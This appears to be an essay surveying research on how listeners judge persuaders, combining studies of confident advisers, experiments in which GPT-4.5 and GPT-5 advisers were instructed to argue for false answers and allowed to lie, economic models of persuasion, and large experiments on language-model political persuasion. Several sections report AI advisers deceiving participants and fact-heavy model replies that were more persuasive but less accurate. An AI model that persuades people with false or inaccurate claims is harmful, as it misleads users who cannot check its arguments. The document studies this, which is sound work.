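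Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, used invented court cases to test how people judge a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong. In the first experiment, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read about a witness to a campus theft. They found her more credible when she said she was absolutely sure, but if she had plainly got a time wrong by an hour and a half, they found her less credible when she was confident than when she was hesitant. In the second experiment, 103 participants compared a confident witness to a car accident with an unsure one, and switched their preference to the unsure witness after learning that both had made a mistake about something else that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what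 you know*, conclude that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they get evidence about how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts.

The studies behind these seemingly opposite results differ in how easily people could find out who was right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied this in *Cheap talk and credibility*. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with prizes for accuracy. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then gave an estimate and said how confident he was, and participants could revise their own. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

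When participants learned after each photograph how close the adviser had come, accurate advisers moved them 0.82 of the way toward the advice and inaccurate ones 0.53, and confidence made no reliable difference. Without that feedback, confident advisers moved them 0.93 of the way and hesitant ones 0.60, and accuracy made no difference.

People in a third group could check how accurate the adviser had been, but had to give up a lottery ticket for each check. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% ever checked, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. This may be the most worrying result for a listener facing a confident speaker who knows nothing, because the adviser's confidence made people both more likely to follow him and less likely to check his accuracy.

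Listeners sometimes still prefer a confident speaker after learning that he performed poorly. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments in which participants compared a confident and a cautious person before and after learning that the two had performed poorly. If the confident person had expressed confidence in words, participants came to prefer the cautious one. If the confidence had shown only in posture and tone of voice, they still preferred the confident one, except when that manner was clearly tied to a specific claim that proved false. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to deniability, since listeners cannot quote a tone of voice back to the speaker as they can his words. A persuader is therefore more likely to keep listeners' support after a mistake if he sounds confident but makes few claims that they can test.

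### Vigilance and gullibility

Some researchers think listeners are not gullible. *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues, argues that humans have evolved ways of guarding against misinformation. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile, and communication would collapse. It hasn't, so the paper concludes that listeners must filter what they hear. They check whether a claim fits what they already believe, and they keep track of who is competent and who means well. Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) goes further, arguing that people more often err by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

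The evolutionary argument is persuasive about communication in general, but it shows only that listening is beneficial on average. Listeners could still do badly in conditions that were rare in the past, such as when a fluent stranger advises them on a technical subject. Checking a claim against existing beliefs also helps only listeners who have relevant beliefs.

A vigilant listener should discount a speaker who doesn't care about the truth, so people's responses to such a speaker are a useful test of vigilance. *Bullshitting and persuasion* (Petrocelli, 2021) reports two experiments in which participants were given strong or weak arguments, presented either as based on evidence or as what Frankfurt called bullshit. Presenting strong arguments as bullshit made them less persuasive, as vigilance would predict, but it made weak arguments more persuasive. Petrocelli suggests that people examine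 a message less carefully when it isn't presented as based on evidence, so they are less likely to notice how strong or weak the argument is.

Listeners also seem to treat carelessness about the truth as less serious than lying. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, reports a study in which people were more likely to believe false information from someone who ignores the truth than from a liar. Repeating the careless speaker's statements made them seem considerably truer. It may be reasonable to trust the careless speaker a little more, since he is sometimes right by accident while a competent liar tries to say false things, but his claims are still not evidence for anything because they don't depend on the facts.

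Better evidence for vigilance comes from experiments where people learned whom to trust without anyone telling them who was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) discusses one by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which participants estimated the dates of historical events with the help of an adviser and came to rely more on better advisers. Someone who is unsure when the US constitution was signed still knows that 1450 is absurd. But the advisers in such experiments give only a number, whereas an adviser in conversation can also give explanations that make a bad answer seem good.

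### Five conversations with an AI adviser

Jones and colleagues therefore tested whether people can learn how reliable an adviser is from conversation. They wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. In one, a person in a canoe on a swimming pool drops a rock into the water, and the participant must say whether the water level rises or falls. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks, which is less water. In a pilot test, 90 students averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing, and only 19% got the canoe question right.

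In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students answered all 30 questions and said how confident they were in each answer. Each then had five short text conversations about five of the questions with "an advisor". The advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. The researchers warned participants that the advisor might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

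In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. After each conversation, the participant gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. In the fifth, the adviser argued against the participant's original answer and was right about half the time in every group. Any difference between groups on the last question should therefore come from the adviser's record.

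Participants were more likely to switch to the adviser's answer on the last question if the adviser had a better record. 95% switched if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Some would have switched by chance, because the researchers had picked a question about which each participant was especially unsure. They estimated the chance rate as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone with no confidence would switch half the time. Average confidence was 0.21, which gives a chance rate of about 40%, clearly below the 61% who switched when the adviser had been wrong all four times.

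The conversations mostly changed how sure people felt. On the last question, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but never told them the correct answers. The differences between the groups vanished, and the advisers succeeded 90%, 88% and 89% of the time. The participants in these two experiments might have differed because the experiments ran at different times, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made persuasion much harder, because the last question was now the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

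The table shows how often the AI adviser persuaded participants on the last question in each experiment. Experiment 4 used a newer model, GPT-5, and adults recruited online.

| Experiment | Feedback | Initial confidence | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
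| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

In Experiment 3, when participants got no feedback, the always-wrong adviser talked 48% of them out of a correct answer they were nearly certain of, while the always-right adviser did this to 38%. The ten-point difference could easily be chance, but the always-right adviser had no detectable advantage, even though participants had just had four conversations in which to notice its quality.

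When participants in the same experiment received feedback, an adviser that had been right four times then persuaded 67% of them to give up a correct answer for a false one. A good track record, Goldman's best kind of evidence, protects a listener against incompetent advisers, but an adviser who knows the answers can build up such a record and then use it to deceive.

In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer, with no reasons. Hints succeeded 17% of the time overall and conversations 42%. With feedback, people discounted bad hints even more than bad conversations, and always-wrong hints succeeded only 6% of the time. Perhaps a fluent explanation distracts people from the AI's poor record, but on the main measure there was no statistically reliable difference between hints and conversations in how much the record mattered.

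A patient talking to a chatbot about her blood pressure is usually in the same position as the participants who got no feedback, so those results matter most here, but they are also the narrowest. They all come from psychology students at one American university, who were not paid for being right, and from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The participants had five short conversations in one sitting, whereas a patient might use a chatbot for months and would presumably discover some errors through other people or experience.

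The persuasive effects are much larger than the roughly ten points typical of similar studies, partly because the adviser always disagreed on the last question, so participants' answers could shift the furthest. In the earlier conversations of Experiment 3, where the adviser agreed half the time, the average shift without feedback was 23 points. Participants may also have deferred more readily to an "advisor" on physics puzzles than they would have to a debater on politics.

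### The same test with human advisers

In Experiment 4, with 386 adults, GPT-5 advised some participants and another participant advised others. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, the figures were 83% for the AI and 50% for the human.

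The human advisers were other people from the same pool, not subject experts or expert persuaders. The researchers assigned them answers at random, and they had to argue against their own view about half the time. The comparison therefore shows that a language model can beat an ordinary person at this task, but not that it can beat an expert. The AI's advantage did not depend on passing for human, since 94% of the people who talked to it correctly guessed that it was an AI.

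More surprisingly, a good track record helped AI advisers much more than human ones. An AI adviser that had always been right succeeded on the last question 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance, although participants had received the same feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers undermined their track records by explaining their answers badly. Even when arguing for the correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

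If that explanation is right, participants gave less weight to a perfect record than to how well the adviser argued at the time. Goldman would advise a novice to do roughly the opposite, because the record is harder to imitate.

In the experiments, people mostly started with high trust in the AI and lost it when they saw errors. They relied heavily on it from the first conversation. There was little evidence that trust builds up over time, since a good record raised the AI's success only from 83% to 90%, and the increase was not statistically reliable. These results fit the work on confidence, in which people presumed that a speaker was reliable until feedback gave them a reason not to.

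### Noticing a false answer and noticing a bad adviser

On the last question in Experiments 1 and 2, the AI adviser was no more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer than when it argued for a false one, although the researchers had predicted that it would be. In Experiment 1 it succeeded 82% of the time with false answers and 76% with true ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

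The researchers did find a truth advantage among confident participants. They pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant, leaving out those where its record could have confused the comparison. They estimated that the share of people who switched was higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong, by about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of the advantage came from participants who had been right and kept their answers. This analysis was exploratory, but Experiment 4, where people were confident from the start, confirmed a truth advantage that the researchers had predicted. Human advisers won 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 won 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that fell just short of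 statistical significance.

Part of the AI's difficulty with false answers was that it sometimes stopped defending them. Across the experiments, it gave up its assigned position in 8% of conversations about a false answer and in only one of 1,467 about a true one. Nearly half of these cases involved a single question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and reaches its full size on day 10. The starter is half its full size on day 9, and it is hard to keep arguing for day 5. When the conversations in which the AI gave up were excluded, the overall truth advantage shrank to just below statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained.

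Confidence offers limited protection. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who said they knew more physics, logic or probability did not resist the adviser any better. People who said they enjoyed effortful thought resisted somewhat better, by about 4 points for each standard deviation on that scale.

As Sperber and Mercier's theory predicts, participants were harder to mislead when they had firm beliefs to check a claim against. But rejecting a speaker's claims did not lead them to distrust the speaker. In the conversations without feedback, participants often rejected the always-wrong adviser's false answers to questions they felt sure about. They then followed it on the last question as readily as other participants followed an adviser that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people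 felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Even participants who concluded that the adviser was unreliable couldn't tell why. After Experiment 1, those with the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and correctly thought it had often been wrong. They thought it almost as likely that the adviser had made honest errors (5.7) as that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9), though only the second was true.

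A listener's best response depends on whether a bad adviser is ignorant or deceptive. If the adviser is merely ignorant, its answers to two-choice questions should be right about half the time, and the listener should ignore it. If it knows the answers and always argues for the wrong ones, its advice is as informative as an honest expert's, and the listener should do the opposite of what it recommends. An adviser that guessed at random would get all four questions wrong only one time in sixteen, so participants with feedback had some grounds for suspecting deceit. But an adviser with the same mistaken intuitions as the students might also have missed all four, and participants could not tell from the conversations which kind they were dealing with.

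## When a rational listener should take a persuasive argument as evidence

A listener who cannot check an argument can still ask how likely she was to hear one that good if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns her answer into a change of belief. Let C mean that the claim is true and A that she hears a convincing case for it. Then

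P(C | A) / P(not C | A) = P(C) / P(not C) × P(A | C) / P(A | not C).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares her chance of hearing a convincing case if the claim is true with her chance if it is false.

Suppose a patient would hear a convincing case for blood pressure tablets 90% of the time if they help and 30% of the time if they don't. Hearing one is three times as likely if the tablets help, so it should raise her belief that they do from 50% to 75%, as a recommendation from an equally reliable doctor would. But if the speaker is her neighbour, a debating champion who could make a convincing case 90% of the time either way, she should stay at 50%, however good his case is. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, which means it should not change anybody's belief.

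A convincing argument can therefore be weaker evidence when it comes from a more skilled persuader. If a speaker learns to make false claims convincing 60% of the time instead of 30%, hearing him should raise the patient's confidence only to 60%. This happens when the added skill helps false claims proportionally more than true ones. A speaker who improved from 45% to 90% with true claims and from 15% to 30% with false ones would be twice as persuasive, but his arguments would be equally strong evidence because the ratio of the two rates would still be 3.

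A speaker's talent for persuasion matters only when the listener can't assess the argument for herself. If she can check every step of a short arithmetic proof, she can accept the conclusion however talented the speaker is, because false claims have no valid proofs.

A failure to convince is evidence too. In the first example, the patient would hear no convincing case 10% of the time if the tablets help and 70% of the time if they don't, so hearing none should lower her belief from 50% to 12.5%. If the tablets don't help, she ends at 75% belief 30% of the time and at 12.5% the other 70%, an average of about 31%. So over many claims, a listener who judged these chances correctly would never move towards the false ones on average, even with a persuader arguing for them. People who do, as in some of Jones and colleagues' experiments with AI advisers, have misjudged how likely they were to hear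 a convincing case.

The percentages in these examples are assumptions. Economists have built models that derive how much a listener should believe from what the speaker knows, what he wants and what he can prove. Four of them differ mainly in the following ways:

| Model | Does the speaker know the answer? | What can the listener check? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | Every fact he states |
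| Cheap talk | Yes | Nothing |
| Bayesian persuasion | No | How he investigated, and the result |
| Persuasion by stories | He need not | The past data, but not his account of them |

### Facts the listener can check

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that he knows how many apples are in each box. He can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says a box holds at least six, a buyer can work out that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, she should conclude that the box is empty. So the seller does best to state the true number, even when it is low.

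Buyers can reason like this without any past experience of the seller. They need to know only that he has the information, wants a high price, and can't get away with a false statement. Milgrom gets the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever is concealed is bad, so the salesman conceals nothing that matters.

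Milgrom points out that this works only if the buyer can check both the salesman's data and his statement that he has reported everything he knows. In a second version of the model, the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he showed her.

This kind of selection can make a true, checkable fact much weaker evidence. Suppose a trial has a 5% chance of a positive result if the drug is useless and an 80% chance if it is effective. One positive trial should raise the patient's belief that the drug works from 50% to 94%. But if the neighbour can search 20 trials and show her the best one, he has a 64% chance of finding a positive result for a useless drug (1 − 0.95²⁰) and is almost certain to find one for an effective drug. The same trial should then raise her belief only to about 61%.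 She can make that correction only if she knows he had 20 trials to choose from.

An ignorant speaker gains little in a disclosure model, although ignorance gives him an excuse for silence. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a speaker who wants people to believe it would show them proof if he had any. If listeners are sure he would have proof whenever the claim was true, his silence should lower their belief to zero. If they think he would have it only half the time, their belief should fall to a third. But an ignorant speaker can't raise their belief, because he has no checkable fact to offer.

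But much of what an expert knows is hard to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". The claim is too vague to verify, and explaining his contribution to ulcer research might mean putting the patient through four years of medical school. Grossman suggests warranties as a substitute. A doctor can guarantee a patient against the return of an illness, and a lawyer can charge $10,000 for winning a case and $1,000 for losing it. In his model, when a seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers infer that the quality is too low for the purchase to be worthwhile.

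A warranty works because both sides can see whether the illness returned, even if the patient never understands why. It protects her against a bad product, but it doesn't show that the seller knows anything, because a neighbour who sincerely believed in a useless remedy might offer the same warranty.

### Words that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model the opposite case, in which the speaker knows the answer, the listener can verify nothing, and the speaker can say anything without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel find that the speaker can still convey some information if his interests are close enough to the listener's.

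A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version. The right decision is a number t, which the listener thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants her decision to match t, while the speaker wants it to match t + β, where β is his bias. Each loses the square of the distance between her decision and the one they want.

Suppose the right dose of a drug, t, is between 0 and 100 milligrams, and a doctor always prefers a dose 10 milligrams higher than the patient would want if she knew everything. If she believed whatever figure he gave, he would add 10 milligrams to the right dose, so she can't take his figures at face value. But suppose he says only "low" or "high", and she understands "low" to mean below some cut-off t₁. She should then take the dose in the middle of the range he indicates, which is t₁/2 after "low" and (t₁ + 100)/2 after "high".

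For the doctor to use the words honestly, he must be indifferent between them exactly at the cut-off. The dose he wants there, t₁ + β, has to lie halfway between the two doses she might take:

t₁ + β = ½ [t₁/2 + (t₁ + 1)/2], which gives t₁ = ½ − 2β.

If the doctor's bias is 10 milligrams, the cut-off is 30. The patient takes 15 milligrams if he says "low" and 65 if he says "high". Suppose she needs 29, so he would like her to take 39. Because "high" is so vague, saying it would lead her to take 65, which is further from 39 than 15 is, so he truthfully says "low".

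A smaller bias allows more categories, which makes the advice more precise. Once the bias reaches 25 milligrams, the cut-off falls to zero and the speaker's words convey no information. The lecture compares this with a job applicant who tells an employer he is a good worker, as every applicant would. Even when the speaker's and listener's interests are close, there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores him.

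Like the job applicant, some persuaders argue for the same conclusion whatever the facts. A rational listener who knows that a persuader does this should disregard everything he says that she can't check. She should also disregard a speaker she knows to be ignorant, since he has no information to pass on. A speaker without knowledge therefore can't persuade a rational listener through cheap talk, as long as she understands what kind of speaker he is.

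The model makes the demanding assumption that the patient knows how large the doctor's bias is. If she wrongly thought he wanted exactly what she wanted, he could name a dose 10 milligrams too high and she would take it.

### A prosecutor who does not know who is guilty

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show that a speaker with no private knowledge can persuade a fully rational listener who knows exactly what the speaker is doing. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both start out thinking there is a 30% chance of guilt.

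The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to summon and which forensic tests to order. The law then obliges him to report the full result. If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he chooses an investigation that reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and also three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

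| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (3/7), or 7/3. The judge's odds of guilt began at 3:7, so they are now even, and she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows only 30% are guilty.

The prosecutor can't do better than this with a judge who shares his starting belief and reasons correctly. She convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so 30 guilty defendants can support at most 60 convictions. If the investigation implicated even one more innocent defendant, guilt would be slightly less likely than innocence, and she would acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that no other way of communicating with such a listener can gain a speaker more than this one.

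The prosecutor's investigation doesn't help the judge. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70. Her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

The prosecutor gains because the judge has to either convict or acquit. Her average belief in guilt is still 30%, since 60 cases at 50% and 40 cases at 0% average to that. If she could set a penalty in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average penalty would be the same under every investigation.

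This is persuasion without knowledge, but only in a limited sense. The prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty, but his results depend partly on guilt, so a defendant they implicate is more likely to be guilty. He does need to know the judge's threshold, which resembles the knowledge of the audience that Plato asked of orators. The patient's neighbour, whose figures don't depend on anything, can't persuade a rational listener in this way.

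The result also depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor investigated. Suppose the prosecutor could secretly repeat the investigation once and report whichever result he preferred. He would then implicate about 47 of the 70 innocent defendants, and a defendant reported as guilty would have only a 39% chance of being guilty. A judge who knew about the second attempt would acquit, but one who didn't would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention some real rules that reduce this problem. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

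### A story that fits facts the listener already has

In these three models, a speaker changes a listener's mind by giving her information. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) considers a persuader who adds no facts, only an interpretation of data the listener already has. The paper calls this interpretation a model, though "story" is closer to ordinary usage. Formally, it specifies how likely the data would be under each possible state of the world.

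In their example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she thought his chance of success was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. His chance is in fact the same for every company, so she should estimate it at 4/7, or 57%. The persuader tells her that the entrepreneur has changed and that only the last three companies count, which would make the estimate 4/5, or 80%.

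The investor chooses between the two stories by asking which makes the record less surprising. Writing θ for the chance of success, the probability of two failures and then three successes is

- ∫(1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%, if the chance never changed;
- ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%, if it changed after the second company.

The listener considers both stories and accepts the false one because it fits five times better. The same could happen to a patient with two high blood pressure readings followed by three normal ones. Her neighbour could tell her that the high readings came from a stressful time at work and no longer count. He could do this without knowing any medicine, as long as he knew the readings and had an idea of what she would accept.

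Of the four models, this one gives an ignorant persuader the most freedom, but it still limits him. A story that makes the data unsurprising usually also implies that the data shouldn't change the listener's mind much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody could present this as a sign that he is the next LeBron James, because free throws are common and players like James are extremely rare. A persuader has more scope when the data are erratic, as in financial markets, because the true story then fits them badly. More data may not help the listener, since a longer record contains more points at which the persuader can say that things changed.

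These results assume listeners who can judge stories but can't invent their own. These listeners judge a story only by how well it fits the data, and have no prior view of how plausible it is. They also make no allowance for the persuader's bias or for the fact that he chose the story after seeing the data.

The startup example depends heavily on the investor having no view in advance. Suppose she had thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a change somewhere in the record, equally likely to come after the first, second, third or fourth company. Weighing all five possibilities, including no change, by Bayes' rule, she would put the next company's chance of success at 61%, instead of the persuader's 80%. His story uses only the point of change that fits best, while she would allow for the others he could have chosen. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results keep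 the same general shape if listeners average over stories or demand a better fit from biased persuaders. The effect can still be much smaller in such cases, as it is here.

In their online appendix, they divide the effect of persuasion on the listener into what she would gain by replacing her own story with the true one and what she then loses because the persuader's story differs from it. The investor already had the true story, so for her there is only the loss.

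### Learning to discount an able persuader

One objection is that listeners who keep meeting skilled persuaders would learn to discount what they say. Listeners in the cheap talk model already discount it completely, and those in the apples example discount it without any experience. If persuasive speech stopped depending on the truth, rational listeners would stop responding to it, and persuaders would gain nothing from it.

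The objection is sound if listeners can tell which speakers to discount, but often they can't. Suppose half the speakers the patient meets are like the doctor, who is convincing 90% of the time when a claim is true and 30% when it is false, and half are like the neighbour, who is convincing 90% of the time either way. If she can't tell them apart, false claims will sound convincing to her 60% of the time, so a convincing case should raise her confidence in a claim from 50% to 60%. If only one speaker in ten is like the neighbour, her confidence should rise to about 71%.

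So a speaker who knows nothing can persuade even a perfectly rational listener, if enough of the people who sound like him do know something. This is probably the best defence of Gorgias that the theory offers. Speakers like the neighbour also make the doctor less persuasive. When half of the speakers are like him, her arguments should move the listener to 60% instead of 75%, although she is as reliable as ever.

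To tell the doctor from the neighbour, the patient needs cases where a speaker convinced her and she later found out that he was wrong. Claims that turn out to be true wouldn't help even an ideal reasoner here, because both speakers are convincing 90% of the time about those. Each case where she was convinced of something false is three times as likely with the neighbour as with the doctor, so two of them would take her from even odds to 90% confidence that she is dealing with someone like the neighbour. In the experiments on advisers, people did not recalibrate without such feedback.

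A listener could also estimate how hard it would have been to make an equally good case for a false claim. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) observes that relatively few economists have studied how hard it is to produce persuasive messages, and identifies the computing resources needed, "natural or artificial", as one of the main sources of difficulty. If a good case takes much more work to make for a false claim than for a true one, most speakers won't bother to make it for a false claim, so hearing a good case is evidence that the claim is true. If anyone can easily make either case, that reason for trusting a good case disappears, and a listener who hasn't noticed the change will give arguments too much weight.

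Besides keeping a record of the speaker's mistakes, a listener can protect himself against persuasion by stories by asking the speaker to say in advance how he will interpret the data, as researchers do when they register a trial. Before the third company opened, the investor could have asked the persuader whether the first two failures would still count. If the persuader had said yes, he would have found it hard to dismiss them after the next three companies succeeded.

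## Why conversations full of factual claims persuade, and what happens to accuracy

A supporting fact impresses listeners partly because they assume the speaker took some trouble to find it. The patient's neighbour might run out of figures about blood pressure tablets after two or three, but a language model can supply more than twenty in one conversation, for either side. The largest test of how this affects people's opinions is a set of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025.

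In three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers used 19 language models to try to persuade British adults of 707 political positions, on subjects from mortgage rates to national security. Some people took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid.

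Conversations with a model changed people's opinions more than messages it wrote. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than the message did. For the newer GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

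### What each change added

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, which strategy the model followed, whether it had information about the participant, and, in the later studies, whether a reward model picked its replies. This let them estimate how much each factor added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
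| Asking for facts and evidence, instead of just asking the model to be as persuasive as it can | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Letting a reward model pick each reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Letting a reward model pick each reply (companies' own models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
| Using ten times the computing power in pre-training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
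| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The "open models", Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, are ones that outsiders can download and retrain. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave most of these models the same basic training in conversation. Among them, each tenfold increase in the computing power used in pre-training added 1.8 points to the shift in opinion. The smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), moved opinion by 1.2 points, which could be chance. The largest, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, moved it by 8.7 points.

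Size was a poor predictor of how persuasive the companies' own models were, and each company had post-trained its models in its own undisclosed way. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger, and more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.6), which is probably the same size. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. If they are right about the sizes, OpenAI's changes to post-training had more effect than any plausible increase in scale would, and nothing indicates that OpenAI made those changes to persuade people.

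The researchers tried two kinds of post-training of their own. In one, they trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, which made almost no difference. In the other, the reward model picked the replies, which worked well. Imitation may have done little because a conversation can succeed when the listener is easy to persuade, and a model that imitates it may then copy nothing useful. The reward model instead compares different replies to the same person. Using it helped the companies' own models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

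The researchers tested a modern version of Plato's advice to fit a speech to its listener by giving some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. In the later studies they added up to nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. The gain was never more than one point. Knowing the audience may still be useful, because every model could read what the participant wrote during the conversation, and the reward model had learned what tends to persuade people in general. That general knowledge apparently helped more than the added details about the individual.

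### Facts against stories and moral appeals

The eight strategies came from research on political persuasion. The instruction to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.3 points over the basic instruction to be persuasive. Letting the persuader choose among all the strategies added 1.4 points, and techniques from British parliamentary debates added 1.3. Telling stories and stressing that other people agree made no difference. Appealing to the listener's moral values lowered persuasion by 0.8 points, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own views before arguing, lowered it by 1.5.

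Hackenburg and colleagues warn that some of these techniques may work worse for an AI than for a person. Personal stories are an obvious example, since a language model has no personal experience to share. The ranking is therefore good evidence of which techniques work for these models, but weaker evidence of what persuades people in general.

The researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effects across all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among the companies'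 own models.

The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so the experiments don't establish that each extra claim moves the listener another third of a point. An instruction to use evidence may also change a reply's tone, structure and relevance. The number of claims doesn't fit the results well either. Among the open models, the reward model added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would explain about 0.35 points. In the third study, the instruction to stress other people's agreement produced 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 for the bare instruction, but was 0.9 points less persuasive. Similarly, a patient might hear a dozen accurate figures about how many people take blood pressure tablets without learning anything about whether she should take them.

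The four models in the third study show the same thing. "Learned" is participants' average agreement, from 0 to 100, that they had learned a lot from the conversation.

| Model | Instruction | Claims | Accurate | Learned | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Facts | 11 | 84% | 72 | 10.4 |
| | Other | 3 | 90% | 66 | 8.5 |
| Grok-3 | Facts | 35 | 45% | 75 | 11.8 |
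| | Other | 13 | 73% | 66 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Facts | 22 | 72% | 79 | 15.5 |
| | Other | 8 | 82% | 67 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Facts | 28 | 62% | 80 | 15.4 |
| | Other | 9 | 78% | 71 | 11.8 |

Every model was more persuasive when instructed to use facts. But Grok-3 made the most claims and was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made far fewer. Participants' feeling of having learned something matches the persuasive effects better than the number of claims does. It also correlated more strongly with persuasion across the eight strategies (0.90, against 0.77 for the number of claims), though both estimates are imprecise. Since participants rated their learning afterwards, some may have said they had learned a lot because the model had changed their minds.

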